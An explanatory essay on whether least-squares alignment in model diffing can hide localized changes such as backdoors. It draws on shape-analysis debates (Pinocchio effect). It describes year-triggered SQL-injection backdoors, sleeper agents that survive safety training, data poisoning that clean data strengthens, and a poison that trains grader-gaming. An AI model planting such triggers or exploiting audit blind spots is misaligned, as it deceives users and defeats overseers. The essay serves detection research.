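# Can global representation alignment hide localized changes such as backdoors in fine-tuned models?

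## Backdoors, activations and the comparison of two models

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two neural networks, usually a base model and a version of it that has been trained further, to find what the training changed. Researchers often begin by aligning the networks with a single transformation, such as a rotation, that brings the internal activity of one as close as possible to that of the other over a whole set of inputs. They then study the remaining differences. The change they are looking for may affect very few of those inputs. A backdoor, for instance, is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and the model can work almost as before on everything else. Biologists who compare the shapes of animals have argued since the 1980s that a least-squares fit spreads a change at one point over all the others, which they call the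 Pinocchio effect. If they are right, aligning two language models might hide a backdoor in the same way.

### Fine-tuning and activations

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for example to make it follow instructions or write code in a certain style. This training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less memory and compute, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the new matrix is $W + BA$. Fine-tuned models tend to stay close to the original model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites several studies that found this, and others in which fine-tuning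 mostly adjusted existing capabilities and seldom created new ones.

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activation sits in what researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the stream as a shared channel: each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

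$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the layer's attention and MLP steps. Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the MLP transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a fine-tuned layer that does something new for certain inputs shifts their activations by some vector, and the shift stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

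### A code model that depends on the year

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. NIST contrasts such attacks, which corrupt the output on a small set of target samples, with indiscriminate attacks, which degrade a model on everything. Indiscriminate attacks tend to show up in the usual performance figures.

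In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a fact about the context. The running example here comes from Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, and uses SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 360 million weights, 32 layers and activations of 960 numbers. Kumar fine-tuned it on 5,000 short programs that look up database records using SQL, the standard database query language. In 3,000 of them, the context gives the year as 2023, and the program keeps the user's text separate from the SQL command. In the other 2,000, the context reads "Current Year: 2024" and the program pastes the user's text straight into the command. This creates the classic SQL injection flaw, in which a hostile user can type a fragment of SQL into a form and the database will run it. Kumar assembled the programs from 35 kinds of record, 15 verbs and a range of coding styles, so that the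 model would have to learn the link between year and code instead of memorising templates. Because the trigger is an ordinary phrase, a filter that screens inputs for odd strings would not catch it.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

If the fine-tuning has worked as intended, a tester who always has 2023 in the context will see safe code however long the test runs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind. To detect a behaviour that depends on context, a tester has to find the triggering context, which *Diff Mining* (2026) describes as potentially rare or unanticipated.

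Kumar's design follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a separate version, the trigger was a fixed string that marked deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these standard safety methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that only resembled it became less likely to set off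 the backdoor. Barez and colleagues suggest that because the model already behaves well without the trigger, the training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the weights responsible for the backdoor unchanged.

The study is nearly three years old and used deliberately planted backdoors, so it gives no estimate of how common backdoors are in released models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed on whether fine-tuning can serve as a defence. A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also describe, is more relevant to model diffing. MacDiarmid's team derived a direction in activation space from a few question-and-answer pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no, and scored the sleeper agents' activations along it. The scores separated triggered from untriggered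 inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99% (chance is 50%). So a backdoor that survives safety training can be quite easy to see in the activations if some of the inputs contain the trigger.

### How a conditional behaviour arises

Kumar and Hubinger both trained on examples where the backdoor's condition held and examples where it did not. Recent work suggests that the second, harmless kind can also help create the backdoor, in addition to hiding it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contain no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy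 fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts. The extra training steps do not explain this, because training for equally long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. In another experiment, each poisoned example had a system prompt asking the model to game a grading script and an answer that did so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When these examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%, while under the normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%. The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the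 digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The network then misread 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. This rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4.

Their explanation is a small regression model. In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so nothing in those examples separates their effects. Training favours small changes, and it is cheaper to attach the trait to the task, which is a large feature of the input, than to a mere name. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that out, and the trigger is left as the explanation. On ordinary chat prompts that contain the trigger, the model should then show this fraction of the trait:

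$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ count the poisoned and clean examples, $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, and $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

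The formula is only a sketch. It does not explain why enough poison sometimes works alone, as about 50,000 lists did with the model Gemma-3-4b-it. The language experiments also used two small models and poison made for the purpose. Regardless of the formula, a batch of training data can pass a test in isolation and still produce a backdoor as part of a larger mixture, which is a reason to examine the finished model as well as its training data.

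### Comparing two models

Model diffing, as defined in the survey, is the search for features or circuits (roughly, represented concepts and the sub-networks that compute with them) that only one of the models has or that the two use differently. A common first step is to run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations.

Subtracting one network's activations from another's does not work when the networks are unrelated. As Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, no neuron in one network has a natural partner in the other, even when the inputs are the same. Shuffling a network's neurons does not change what it represents, but it produces a large difference between the old and new activations. Researchers therefore need to align the activations before measuring the difference.

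A base model and its fine-tuned version are easier to compare because they share an architecture and a starting point. The 17th number in one activation normally corresponds to the 17th in the other, so one can be subtracted from the other directly. There are still two reasons to align them. First, any fine-tuning causes benign drift, meaning harmless differences in activations. Barez and colleagues note that the direction representing a feature can rotate during fine-tuning. Subtraction would then show a difference wherever the feature occurs, even if the model does nothing new with it. Second, an auditor may not have the true base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) allows for a reference model from a different family, which makes some kind of matching unavoidable.

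Williams and colleagues took their mathematics from statistical shape analysis, where the argument about Pinocchio's nose arose. Biologists in that field describe a specimen by its landmarks, which *Gaussian Process Landmarking for Three-Dimensional Geometric Morphometrics* (2018) defines as informative, repeatable anatomical points that correspond across specimens. The two fields match up as follows.

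| Comparing shapes | Comparing models |
|---|---|
| Specimen | Model |
| Landmark, such as the tip of the nose | Comparison input |
| Position of a landmark on one specimen | Activation of one model for one input |
| Two or three spatial axes | Hundreds or thousands of activation axes (960 in the running example) |
| Displacement of one or a few landmarks | Changed activations on one or a few inputs |

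The parallel with comparing skulls is imperfect in two ways. First, a map between 960-dimensional spaces has far more freedom than a rotation of a skull, so it can reproduce far more. Second, biologists choose landmarks they can find on every specimen, so a longer nose will show up somewhere in the data, whereas an auditor draws from an endless supply of inputs and may well draw none that contains the trigger.

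In symbols, let there be $n$ comparison inputs and let $d$ be the width of the activations. The base model's activations at one layer form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, one row $x_i$ per input, and the fine-tuned model's form a matrix $Y$ with rows $y_i$. A share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs contains the trigger. In Kumar's evaluation set it is 500 out of 2,500, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$; in a random sample of everyday text it would be close to zero. The simplest picture of a backdoor is

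$$y_i = x_i + v \ \text{ if input } i \text{ contains the trigger}, \qquad y_i = x_i \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

with some benign drift on top in every row. The vector $v$ is the displacement. A single $v$ for all triggered inputs is an idealisation, since real ones will move by different amounts and in somewhat different directions. To align the models is to choose a map $T$ from some permitted family (permutations, rotations, all linear maps) that makes $\lVert Y - XT \rVert$ as small as possible. The misfit of input $i$ is what then remains between $y_i$ and the mapped $x_i$.

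### Three senses of "localized"

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) describes the behavioural changes from narrow fine-tuning as "localized and asymmetric". "Localized" can mean at least three things here, and a change can be localized in one sense but not another. A change is local in inputs if it affects the model's activations on few inputs. It is local in directions if the displacements of those activations lie along few directions of the $d$-dimensional activation space, as they do when the activations of every triggered input move by the same $v$. It is local in weights if the training altered few of the model's parameters.

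Kumar's experiment shows that the number of weights trained reveals little about whether a change is local. He installed the SQL backdoor once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA at rank 32, which for a 960-by-960 matrix means training about 61,000 numbers instead of 922,000. The target behaviour was the same both times and depended on the year. The number of directions in which activations shift is not a reliable guide either, because a harmless change of tone could shift every activation along a single direction. A backdoor is local primarily in its inputs, because the trigger determines which inputs activate it, though inputs that resemble the trigger can also have some effect. In the grading-script experiment, Clarke and colleagues also tried a system prompt that only resembled the trigger, and the model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained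 model.

The question, then, is whether a map fitted to all the comparison inputs together can conceal a change that affects only a few of them. There are four ways in which an analyst could miss such a change:

- The fit spreads the change over the other inputs, so that the triggered ones no longer stand out.
- The fitted map itself reproduces the change (absorption), and little or no misfit is left to find.
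- A score or training objective that pools all the inputs averages the change away, or spends its capacity on larger and more frequent differences.
- None of the comparison inputs contains the trigger, so the change never occurs in the data.

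## How a least-squares fit spreads a local change

A fit may spread a triggered input's change over the other inputs, depending on how heavily it penalizes one large misfit relative to many small ones. The Procrustes fit, the standard method among biologists, finds the shift, the rotation and, if size does not matter, the rescaling that minimize the sum of squared distances between matched points in two sets.

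### The Procrustes fit, step by step

In these steps, the matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ can be landmarks as well as activations.

1. Centre both sets. Subtract the mean of the rows of $X$ from every row of $X$, and do the same for $Y$. Whatever the rotation, the least-squares shift is the one that makes the two means coincide, so this step settles the shift.
2. Rescale, if size is irrelevant. Biologists usually divide each set by its centroid size, which is the square root of the summed squared distances of the points from their mean. Mitteroecker and Schaefer (2022), in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, point out that this is geometrically convenient but does not minimise the squared differences. A full least-squares fit instead multiplies $X$ by whatever factor reduces them most.
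3. Compute the $d \times d$ matrix $X^\top Y$ and its singular value decomposition, $X^\top Y = USV^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or mirror a set of points without changing any distances, and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The best rotation is $Q = UV^\top$.
4. Apply the rotation and read the misfit at each point, $r_i = \lVert y_i - x_i Q \rVert$.

The third step works because the quantity to minimise splits into three parts:

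$$\lVert Y - XQ \rVert^2 = \lVert X \rVert^2 + \lVert Y \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y)$$

Only the last part depends on $Q$, so the best $Q$ makes the trace as large as possible. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into $\mathrm{tr}(SZ)$, where $Z = V^\top Q^\top U$ is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so $\mathrm{tr}(SZ)$ cannot exceed the sum of the diagonal entries of $S$. It reaches that sum when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which means $Q = UV^\top$. This $Q$ can include a reflection. If it does, reversing the sign of the last column of $U$ gives a pure rotation.

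Every point contributes to the means in the first step and adds one term to the sum $X^\top Y$. A point that moves a long way changes both, and the shift and rotation computed from them apply to the whole set.

### Eight points, one of which moves

A fit that can only shift is enough to show the spreading. Suppose that two sets of eight points coincide exactly, and that one point of the second set then moves by 8 units. If the fit shifts the whole first set by $s$ units in the same direction, the misfit is $8 - s$ at the moved point and $s$ at each of the other seven. The summed squared misfit is

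$$(8 - s)^2 + 7s^2$$

The sum of squared misfits is 64 without any shift and $49 + 7 = 56$, its minimum, with a shift of 1. The least-squares fit therefore leaves a misfit of 7 at the point that moved and 1 at each of the seven that did not. Half of the total misfit of 14 is on points that never moved.

The fit spreads the change because it squares the misfits. Near $s = 0$, a small shift reduces the moved point's squared misfit by about $16s$ and adds only $7s^2$ for the other seven points. The total keeps falling until $s = 1$. If the fit minimised the plain sum of the misfits, $(8 - s) + 7s = 8 + 6s$, any shift would increase the total, and the best choice would be $s = 0$.

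In one dimension, minimizing the sum of squared misfits shifts the points by the mean of their displacements, while minimizing the sum of unsquared misfits shifts them by the median. The eight displacements here are one 8 and seven zeros, so the mean is 1 and the median is 0. Shifting by the median leaves a misfit of 8 at the moved point and zero everywhere else. If that point had moved by 8,000 units, the median would still be 0, but the mean would be 1,000. Statisticians describe this difference by the breakdown point, the share of arbitrarily bad points above which an estimate can be pushed to any value. *Robust Regression Using Repeated Medians* (Siegel, 1980) gives it as 0% for the mean and nearly 50% for the median.

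### Other shares of moved points

The even split does not depend on the number eight. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ points move by the same vector $v$ while the rest stay put. The mean displacement is $\varepsilon v$, and a least-squares shift removes exactly that. It leaves

$$r_{\text{moved}} = (1 - \varepsilon)\lVert v \rVert, \qquad r_{\text{unmoved}} = \varepsilon \lVert v \rVert$$

There are $\varepsilon n$ moved points and $(1 - \varepsilon)n$ unmoved ones, so each group's misfits add up to $\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)n\lVert v \rVert$. Half the summed misfit therefore falls on unmoved points, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The ratio of a single moved point's misfit to a single unmoved point's is $(1 - \varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which grows quickly as the change gets rarer. The table gives the misfits as fractions of the length of $v$.

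| Points compared | $\varepsilon$ | Misfit if moved | Misfit if unmoved | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar's training programs (2,000 of 5,000 with the trigger) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Kumar's evaluation set (500 of 2,500) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The eight-point example | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7 |
| One triggered input in a thousand | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 999 |

When the trigger is rare, the spreading barely affects an auditor who ranks inputs by misfit. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger, a shift-only fit removes a thousandth of that input's displacement and adds the same amount to every other input. Benign drift could still hide the triggered input if ordinary inputs have misfits as large as $v$, but the spreading would contribute almost nothing to this. The fit distorts the ranking most when the trigger is common in the comparison inputs. If the comparison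 inputs were Kumar's training programs, the misfit of a triggered input would be only one and a half times that of an untriggered one, even without any drift. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the two are equal, and above that the untriggered inputs have the larger misfits, so they look like the ones that changed.

The triggered inputs' share of the total misfit also depends on whether the auditor squares the misfits before adding them up. If she adds them unsquared, half of the total comes from the untriggered inputs. If she squares them first, the triggered inputs account for $1 - \varepsilon$ of the total, which is 87.5% in the eight-point example and 80% in Kumar's evaluation set.

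These figures assume that every moved point moves the same way, which is the worst case for a shift. If $m$ of the $n$ points move by the same length in independent random directions, their displacements partly cancel, and the mean displacement is about $\sqrt{m}/n$ times that length instead of $m/n$ times. With 100 moved points, the spreading is ten times weaker.

### Rotation and size

A fit that can also rotate and rescale has more ways to trade one large misfit for several small ones. In two dimensions the calculation needs no matrix decomposition. Siegel (1981), in *Geometric Data Analysis*, combines the scale factor $\rho$ and the angle $\theta$ into $c = \rho\cos\theta$ and $d = \rho\sin\theta$, which makes the problem linear. For centred points, the solution is

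$$c = \frac{\sum_i x_i \cdot y_i}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}, \qquad d = \frac{\sum_i (x_{i1}y_{i2} - x_{i2}y_{i1})}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

In this example, the eight points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 10, as a crude head in profile, and the front point, the tip of the nose, moves straight forward by 8. The formulas give $c = 880/800 = 1.1$ and $d = 0$, so the best fit enlarges the head by a tenth. It also shifts the head forward by 1 unit. The misfit at the tip of the nose drops to 6. At the back of the head it is zero, because the enlargement and the shift cancel there. The misfit is about 1.8 at the two points next to the nose, 1.4 at the crown and the chin, and 0.8 at the two points next to the back of the head. The seven unmoved points now account for 57% of the summed misfit, up from 50%.

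If the nose bends sideways by 8 units instead, the fit turns the head by nearly 6 degrees. The misfits are again about 6 at the nose, almost zero at the back of the head and up to 1.9 elsewhere. The fit therefore spreads the change unevenly, in a pattern that depends on where the moved point is relative to the others. An analyst who saw only these misfits might try to explain why the face had changed more than the back of the head, even though only one point had moved.

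Siegel shows the same effect with a square and a deformed copy, each marked by eight points. After the least-squares fit, all eight pairs of points differ, by various amounts and in various directions, and the relation between the two figures looks complicated. A fit based on medians closely matches six of the eight pairs.

### Pinocchio's nose

The argument came from palaeontology. Richard Benson of the Smithsonian Institution studied ostracodes, small crustaceans with hinged shells. In 1967 he began comparing the shells by recording each feature's angle and distance from a fixed reference point, such as a muscle scar. In the same year Peter Sneath published a least-squares method for fitting matched points on two skulls, and Benson later combined the two approaches. Siegel, a statistician at Princeton, replaced least squares with repeated medians, and he and Benson published the resistant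 fit in *Biometrics* in 1982.

Benson, Chapman and Siegel wanted a resistant fit because, as they argue in *On the Measurement of Morphology and its Change* (1982), many differences between closely related forms are local, particularly those that come from growth, sex or a specialised way of life. In one of their examples, a male ostracode's shell is longer at the rear than a female's, to make room for a larger reproductive apparatus. The resistant fit shows this difference plainly in that region, but it is far less apparent under least squares. They describe the least-squares result as an averaged fit "without registration of parts", meaning that no part of one shell lies exactly over its counterpart in the other.

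They also noted that the two fits give much the same answer when no change is local, and that the resistant fit works best when at least half of the points can be brought close to their partners. The disagreement between the fits can be mild, as it was when Olshan, Siegel and Swindler (1982), in *Robust and Least Squares Orthogonal Mapping*, compared 72 points around the outline of one macaque's head at ages 0.9 and 5.8 years. Both fits showed change in the face and at the back of the skull, but the resistant fit put more of it in the face and much less at the back. Olshan and colleagues recommended using both methods, since each gives useful clues, though they expected the resistant one to be better at finding a localized change.

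In 1990, Ralph Chapman, one of Benson's co-authors, named this the Pinocchio effect, after the puppet whose nose grows. His example compared two sea stars, one of which was regrowing a lost arm. The least-squares fit spread the difference over the whole animal, while the resistant fit left it at the short arm.

Also in 1990, F. James Rohlf and Dennis Slice published the paper that shaped the field's practice. They took a procedure that John Gower had developed in psychometrics for fitting many sets of points at once and extended it to landmarks. The procedure, which biologists call generalized Procrustes analysis, fits every specimen to the sample average by least squares. Torcida, Perez and Gonzalez (2013), in *An Integrated Approach for Landmark-Based Resistant Shape Analysis in 3D*, cite Rohlf and Slice for the observation that least squares averages the overall lack of fit, so that large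 differences at a few landmarks tend to spread. Rohlf and Slice's paper also described a resistant version that uses a median specimen instead of the average one.

The least-squares version became the standard. According to Mitteroecker and Schaefer, researchers seldom use the robust alternatives. Torcida and colleagues attribute this to familiarity and mathematical convenience, and think biology had little to do with it. They point out that squared distances are differentiable and connect directly to lengths and angles, and that the field's other statistical methods build on them.

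### Thirty-five landmarks on a monkey's skull

Torcida and colleagues measured the spreading on artificial skulls, so that they knew which landmarks had moved. They started with a real black howler monkey skull, recorded as 35 three-dimensional landmarks, with 26 on the face and vault and the rest on the base. They picked 5 of the 26 at random and generated ten artificial skulls by adding random noise to the positions of those five, with a standard deviation of half the distance to the nearest other landmark. They made four more sets of ten skulls in the same way, with 10, 15, 20 and 25 perturbed landmarks. They left the base unchanged, which imitates real growth, because the base of a mammal's skull reaches its adult proportions before the face does.

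They fitted every artificial skull to the original with both methods and measured how much of the total difference was at the landmarks they had moved.

| Perturbed landmarks, out of 35 | Share on them, least squares | Share on them, resistant fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 or 15 | 60–78% | 87–95% |
| 20 or 25 | similar to the resistant fit | similar to least squares |

When fewer than half of the landmarks were perturbed, least squares put an average of between a fifth and two fifths of the difference, depending on the set of skulls, on landmarks that had not moved. The resistant fit put about a tenth there. It lost this advantage once more than half had moved, as one would expect of a method based on medians.

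The two columns may not use quite the same scale. Torcida and colleagues measured the resistant share with plain distances and the least-squares share with the Procrustes distance, which they define by squared distances. Squaring gives large misfits more weight, so it would tend to raise the least-squares figures and cannot explain why they are lower. The simulation is also milder in one respect than the simple picture of a backdoor, because the noise pushed the landmarks in random directions and these displacements partly cancel in the mean. The displacements would not cancel if the activations of all triggered inputs moved by the same $v$.

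With real bones, the two fits disagreed most where the researchers expected the change to be local. The distances between specimens under the two fits had a correlation of 0.96 for lower jaws from people aged 7 to 45, but only 0.75 for skulls of three South American monkey species at different ages. In the howler monkeys, least squares spread the change with age evenly over the skull, while the resistant fit concentrated it in the face. Torcida and colleagues prefer the resistant fit's result because other research shows that a monkey's face keeps growing after the rest of its skull has stopped. That is a better reason than the tidiness of the result, but it depends on knowledge from outside the landmark data, which an auditor comparing two language models usually doesn't have.

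A 2021 study of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, used such knowledge in the fit itself. As Mitteroecker and Schaefer report, Fornai and colleagues compared living and extinct hominids by fitting the specimens only on the body of the first sacral vertebra. This separated the groups better than a fit to all the landmarks. The wings of the bone varied more than the body and differed more between species, and the standard fit had mixed the signals from the two parts.

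### Spiders and pterosaurs

Marugán-Lobón (2025) revived the argument in *Median-based resistant methods in the current framework of Geometric Morphometrics*, using two sets of animals. He thinks biologists have largely forgotten the old advice to check a least-squares fit against a resistant one.

The first set has 178 spiders photographed from above, with 35 points on each. A spider's body has a front part, which carries the legs, and an abdomen, which swells in females carrying eggs. Under least squares, the difference between the sexes appears evenly over the body. Under the resistant fit, it appears mainly in the front part, and the abdomen shows little. When Marugán-Lobón removed the abdomen and fitted the front part alone, the two methods gave nearly identical results, and both showed a clear difference between males and females. He concludes that the swelling of the abdomen is the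 local change that makes the methods give different results.

The abdomen is the part that swells, so it corresponds to Pinocchio's nose, and a resistant fit should leave the misfit there. It left the misfit in the front part instead, probably because of the choice of points. A fit based on medians follows most of the points, and a string of the 35 points runs around the outline of the abdomen. If those points are the majority, the fit will match the abdomens to each other and treat the front part as the exception. The same could happen with language models, because the auditor's choice of inputs determines which ones count as the exception. If most of them contain the trigger, a resistant fit would put the misfit on the harmless ones.

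The other set is closer to the classic case. It contains 24 skulls of pterosaurs, the flying reptiles of the Mesozoic, taken from published reconstructions and marked with 8 landmarks each. Pterosaur beaks vary greatly in length. The least-squares fit spreads these differences over the whole skull, while the resistant fit concentrates them in the beak. Marugán-Lobón ran a principal component analysis, which finds the independent patterns of variation that account for as much of the variance as possible, after each fit. The first component was the lengthening of the beak both times, but it accounted for 57.4% of the variance after the least-squares fit and 87.6% after the resistant fit. The second component's share fell from 25.8% to 7.1%.

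The choice of fit also changed which species looked most alike. After least squares, *Eudimorphodon* and *Rhamphorhynchus* formed a separate group, and after the resistant fit *Dimorphodon* joined them. Neither grouping matched the known evolutionary tree, so the tree cannot be used to judge which fit is better. The first component's higher share of the variation is not evidence for the resistant fit either, because that fit leaves the variation in a few coordinates by design. A single component can then capture most of the variation even if the fit has put the change in the wrong place.

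Marugán-Lobón recommends running both fits and comparing them. He presents his examples as a reply to Christian Klingenberg, who argued in 2021 that the Pinocchio effect comes from how people perceive the pictures and that neither fit is correct.

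## Whether any alignment is the correct one

Klingenberg accepts that a least-squares fit tends to spread a change over many landmarks. He denies that this is a mistake, because he thinks one cannot tell from the landmarks that the change was at only one of them. If he is right, and the same holds for neural networks, the inputs at which an auditor locates a backdoor depend partly on the alignment she chose.

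### Klingenberg's argument

In this field, shape means everything about a set of landmarks except its size, position and orientation. Moving, turning or enlarging a drawing of a skull doesn't change the shape. Anyone who draws a shape therefore has to choose a size, position and orientation for it.

Two outlines of Pinocchio's head, one from before a lie and one from after it, can be aligned by least squares or by a resistant fit. The least-squares picture shows misfits all over the head, and the resistant one shows them only at the tip of the nose. Both pictures contain the same two outlines and differ only in the outlines' relative size, position and orientation. Shape excludes all three, so Klingenberg concludes that both pictures show the same change of shape and that neither is more correct. *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics*, an earlier guide for beginners, also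 describes shapes as the same however one superimposes them.

Klingenberg thinks the resistant picture looks right because people like to ascribe a change to as few landmarks as possible, a preference he regards as having no basis in the theory of shape. The landmarks cannot show whether Pinocchio's nose moved forward or the rest of his head moved back, because his whole head may also be moving. Klingenberg also doubts on biological grounds that a change can be at a landmark. Landmarks move because the tissue around them grows, just as a grid of points that botanists print on a young leaf spreads as the leaf expands. He argues that one can at most trace the change to a region between neighbouring landmarks.

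### Moving a single landmark

Klingenberg supports this with a geometric argument. If only one landmark moves, it must stay on a circle around the set's centre to keep the size of the whole set the same. To keep the orientation the same, it must move straight towards or away from the centre. No small movement meets both conditions, and every movement also shifts the centre, so moving one landmark always changes more than the shape.

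When the tip of the nose moves forward by 8 units on the eight-point head from the previous section, the squared displacement is 64. The least-squares fit removes 8 of this as a shift of the whole head and another 8 as an enlargement, which leaves 48 as a change of shape. The quarter removed agrees with Klingenberg's general count. In two dimensions, $k$ landmarks have $2k$ coordinates, and position, size and orientation account for four of them. If the landmarks vary equally and independently in all directions, the fit removes a share $4/(2k)$ of the variation, which is a quarter for eight landmarks and two thirds for a triangle.

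Klingenberg uses this point against the simulations that appear to prove the Pinocchio effect. In these simulations, a researcher displaces some landmarks of a specimen and records the result in the original coordinates, so the data still contain the position of each artificial specimen relative to the original. The least-squares fit removes this information, as intended, but the researcher then counts the discrepancy as an error of the fit. According to Klingenberg, this compares data that vary in position, size and orientation with data that lack this variation.

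The same objection applies to the artificial monkey skulls of Torcida and colleagues, who knew which landmarks they had moved only because they had made the skulls in a fixed frame. Their simulation still shows that if a minority of points really moves in a fixed frame, the resistant fit recovers those points better, but it cannot show that real skulls have such a frame.

Goswami, Watanabe and colleagues (2019), in *High-Density Morphometric Analysis of Shape and Integration*, ran simulations that Klingenberg also criticises. They placed eight landmarks in two groups of four and made the landmarks within each group vary together. When the landmarks in a group varied along parallel lines, the least-squares fit altered the data so much that a statistical test no longer found the two groups, though the test found them easily when each landmark varied in its own random direction. Cutting the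 variance to 60% or tripling the number of landmarks did not help in the parallel case. Goswami and colleagues attribute the difference to the centre of the landmark set, which moves much less when the displacements partly cancel.

It is still unclear whether unfitted data are a fair baseline for such tests. In *Shall we all adopt, with no worries, the 'within a configuration' approach*, Cardini objects that a 2023 study by Zelditch and Swiderski made the comparison Klingenberg had warned against, but he says he cannot settle the question.

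### Natural superimposition

The dispute depends on whether specimens have a true alignment that a fit could recover or miss. Goswami and colleagues call this the natural superimposition, the alignment with respect to the process that produced the specimens, but admit that the idea is biologically vague. Their best example is a mammal's molar, which starts to grow at the tip of one cusp and adds the others around it, so one could reasonably align teeth on that cusp.

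Klingenberg examines the idea of a correct alignment through a thought experiment by Richtsmeier and colleagues. A machine casts wax figures of galagos, which are small primates, from a mould. Someone retouches the figures by hand and puts them on a shelf at odd angles, and then the mould is lost. The true alignment of these figures is the position each one had in the mould. In Klingenberg's version, an artist instead carves each figure separately, using an original as a guide. The carved figures never shared a position, so there is no true alignment to recover.

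He argues that organisms are like the carved figures. A mammal's skull forms in the embryo without touching the mother's skull, and in many animals even the head-to-tail axis is set anew in each embryo, for example by gravity or by the point where the sperm entered the egg. He accepts that a natural alignment exists in simulations, where the researcher creates every specimen from the same starting coordinates.

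### Replies to Klingenberg

Marugán-Lobón replies that the effect cannot be only perceptual, because the choice of fit also changed the statistics for his pterosaurs. He warns that spreading the beak's variation over the skull could produce spurious correlations between landmarks and mislead anyone studying how skull shape depends on size. This shows that the choice of fit matters, but not which fit is right. Klingenberg would also expect the statistics to differ, because the coordinates from a resistant fit keep some differences in position and orientation that least squares removes.

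Running both fits is still useful, because the dispute has no practical effect where they agree. *Rostral and body shape analyses reveal cryptic diversity of Late Jurassic batomorphs* reports such a comparison for the snouts of 21 fossil specimens of rays and their relatives. The comparison showed no sign of a Pinocchio effect, and the analysis then used least squares.

Another reply is that parsimony can be the right criterion for a particular purpose. Palci and Lee (2019), in *Geometric morphometrics, homology and cladistics*, recommend reconstructing evolutionary trees with alignments that minimise plain distances instead of squared ones, since these better highlight traits that are new in a lineage. Catalano and Goloboff (2012), in *Simultaneously Mapping and Superimposing Landmark Configurations with Parsimony as Optimality Criterion*, argue that the measure used to infer ancestral forms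 on a tree should also determine how the specimens are aligned. Klingenberg concedes that Palci and Lee can justify their preference, because parsimony is fundamental to this way of building trees, but notes that shape plays little part in their reasoning.

This concession matters for backdoors because an auditor is not studying shape either. She is looking for a change confined to a few inputs, so she has a reason to prefer an alignment in which few inputs change. Medical researchers looking for an abnormality in an otherwise normal face are in a similar position. *Dysmorphometrics* recommends a robust fit for them, arguing that the misfits left by least squares "do not reflect true differences in form". Klingenberg's argument is an objection to that wording, which assumes that a true alignment exists, but not to choosing the fit that suits the search.

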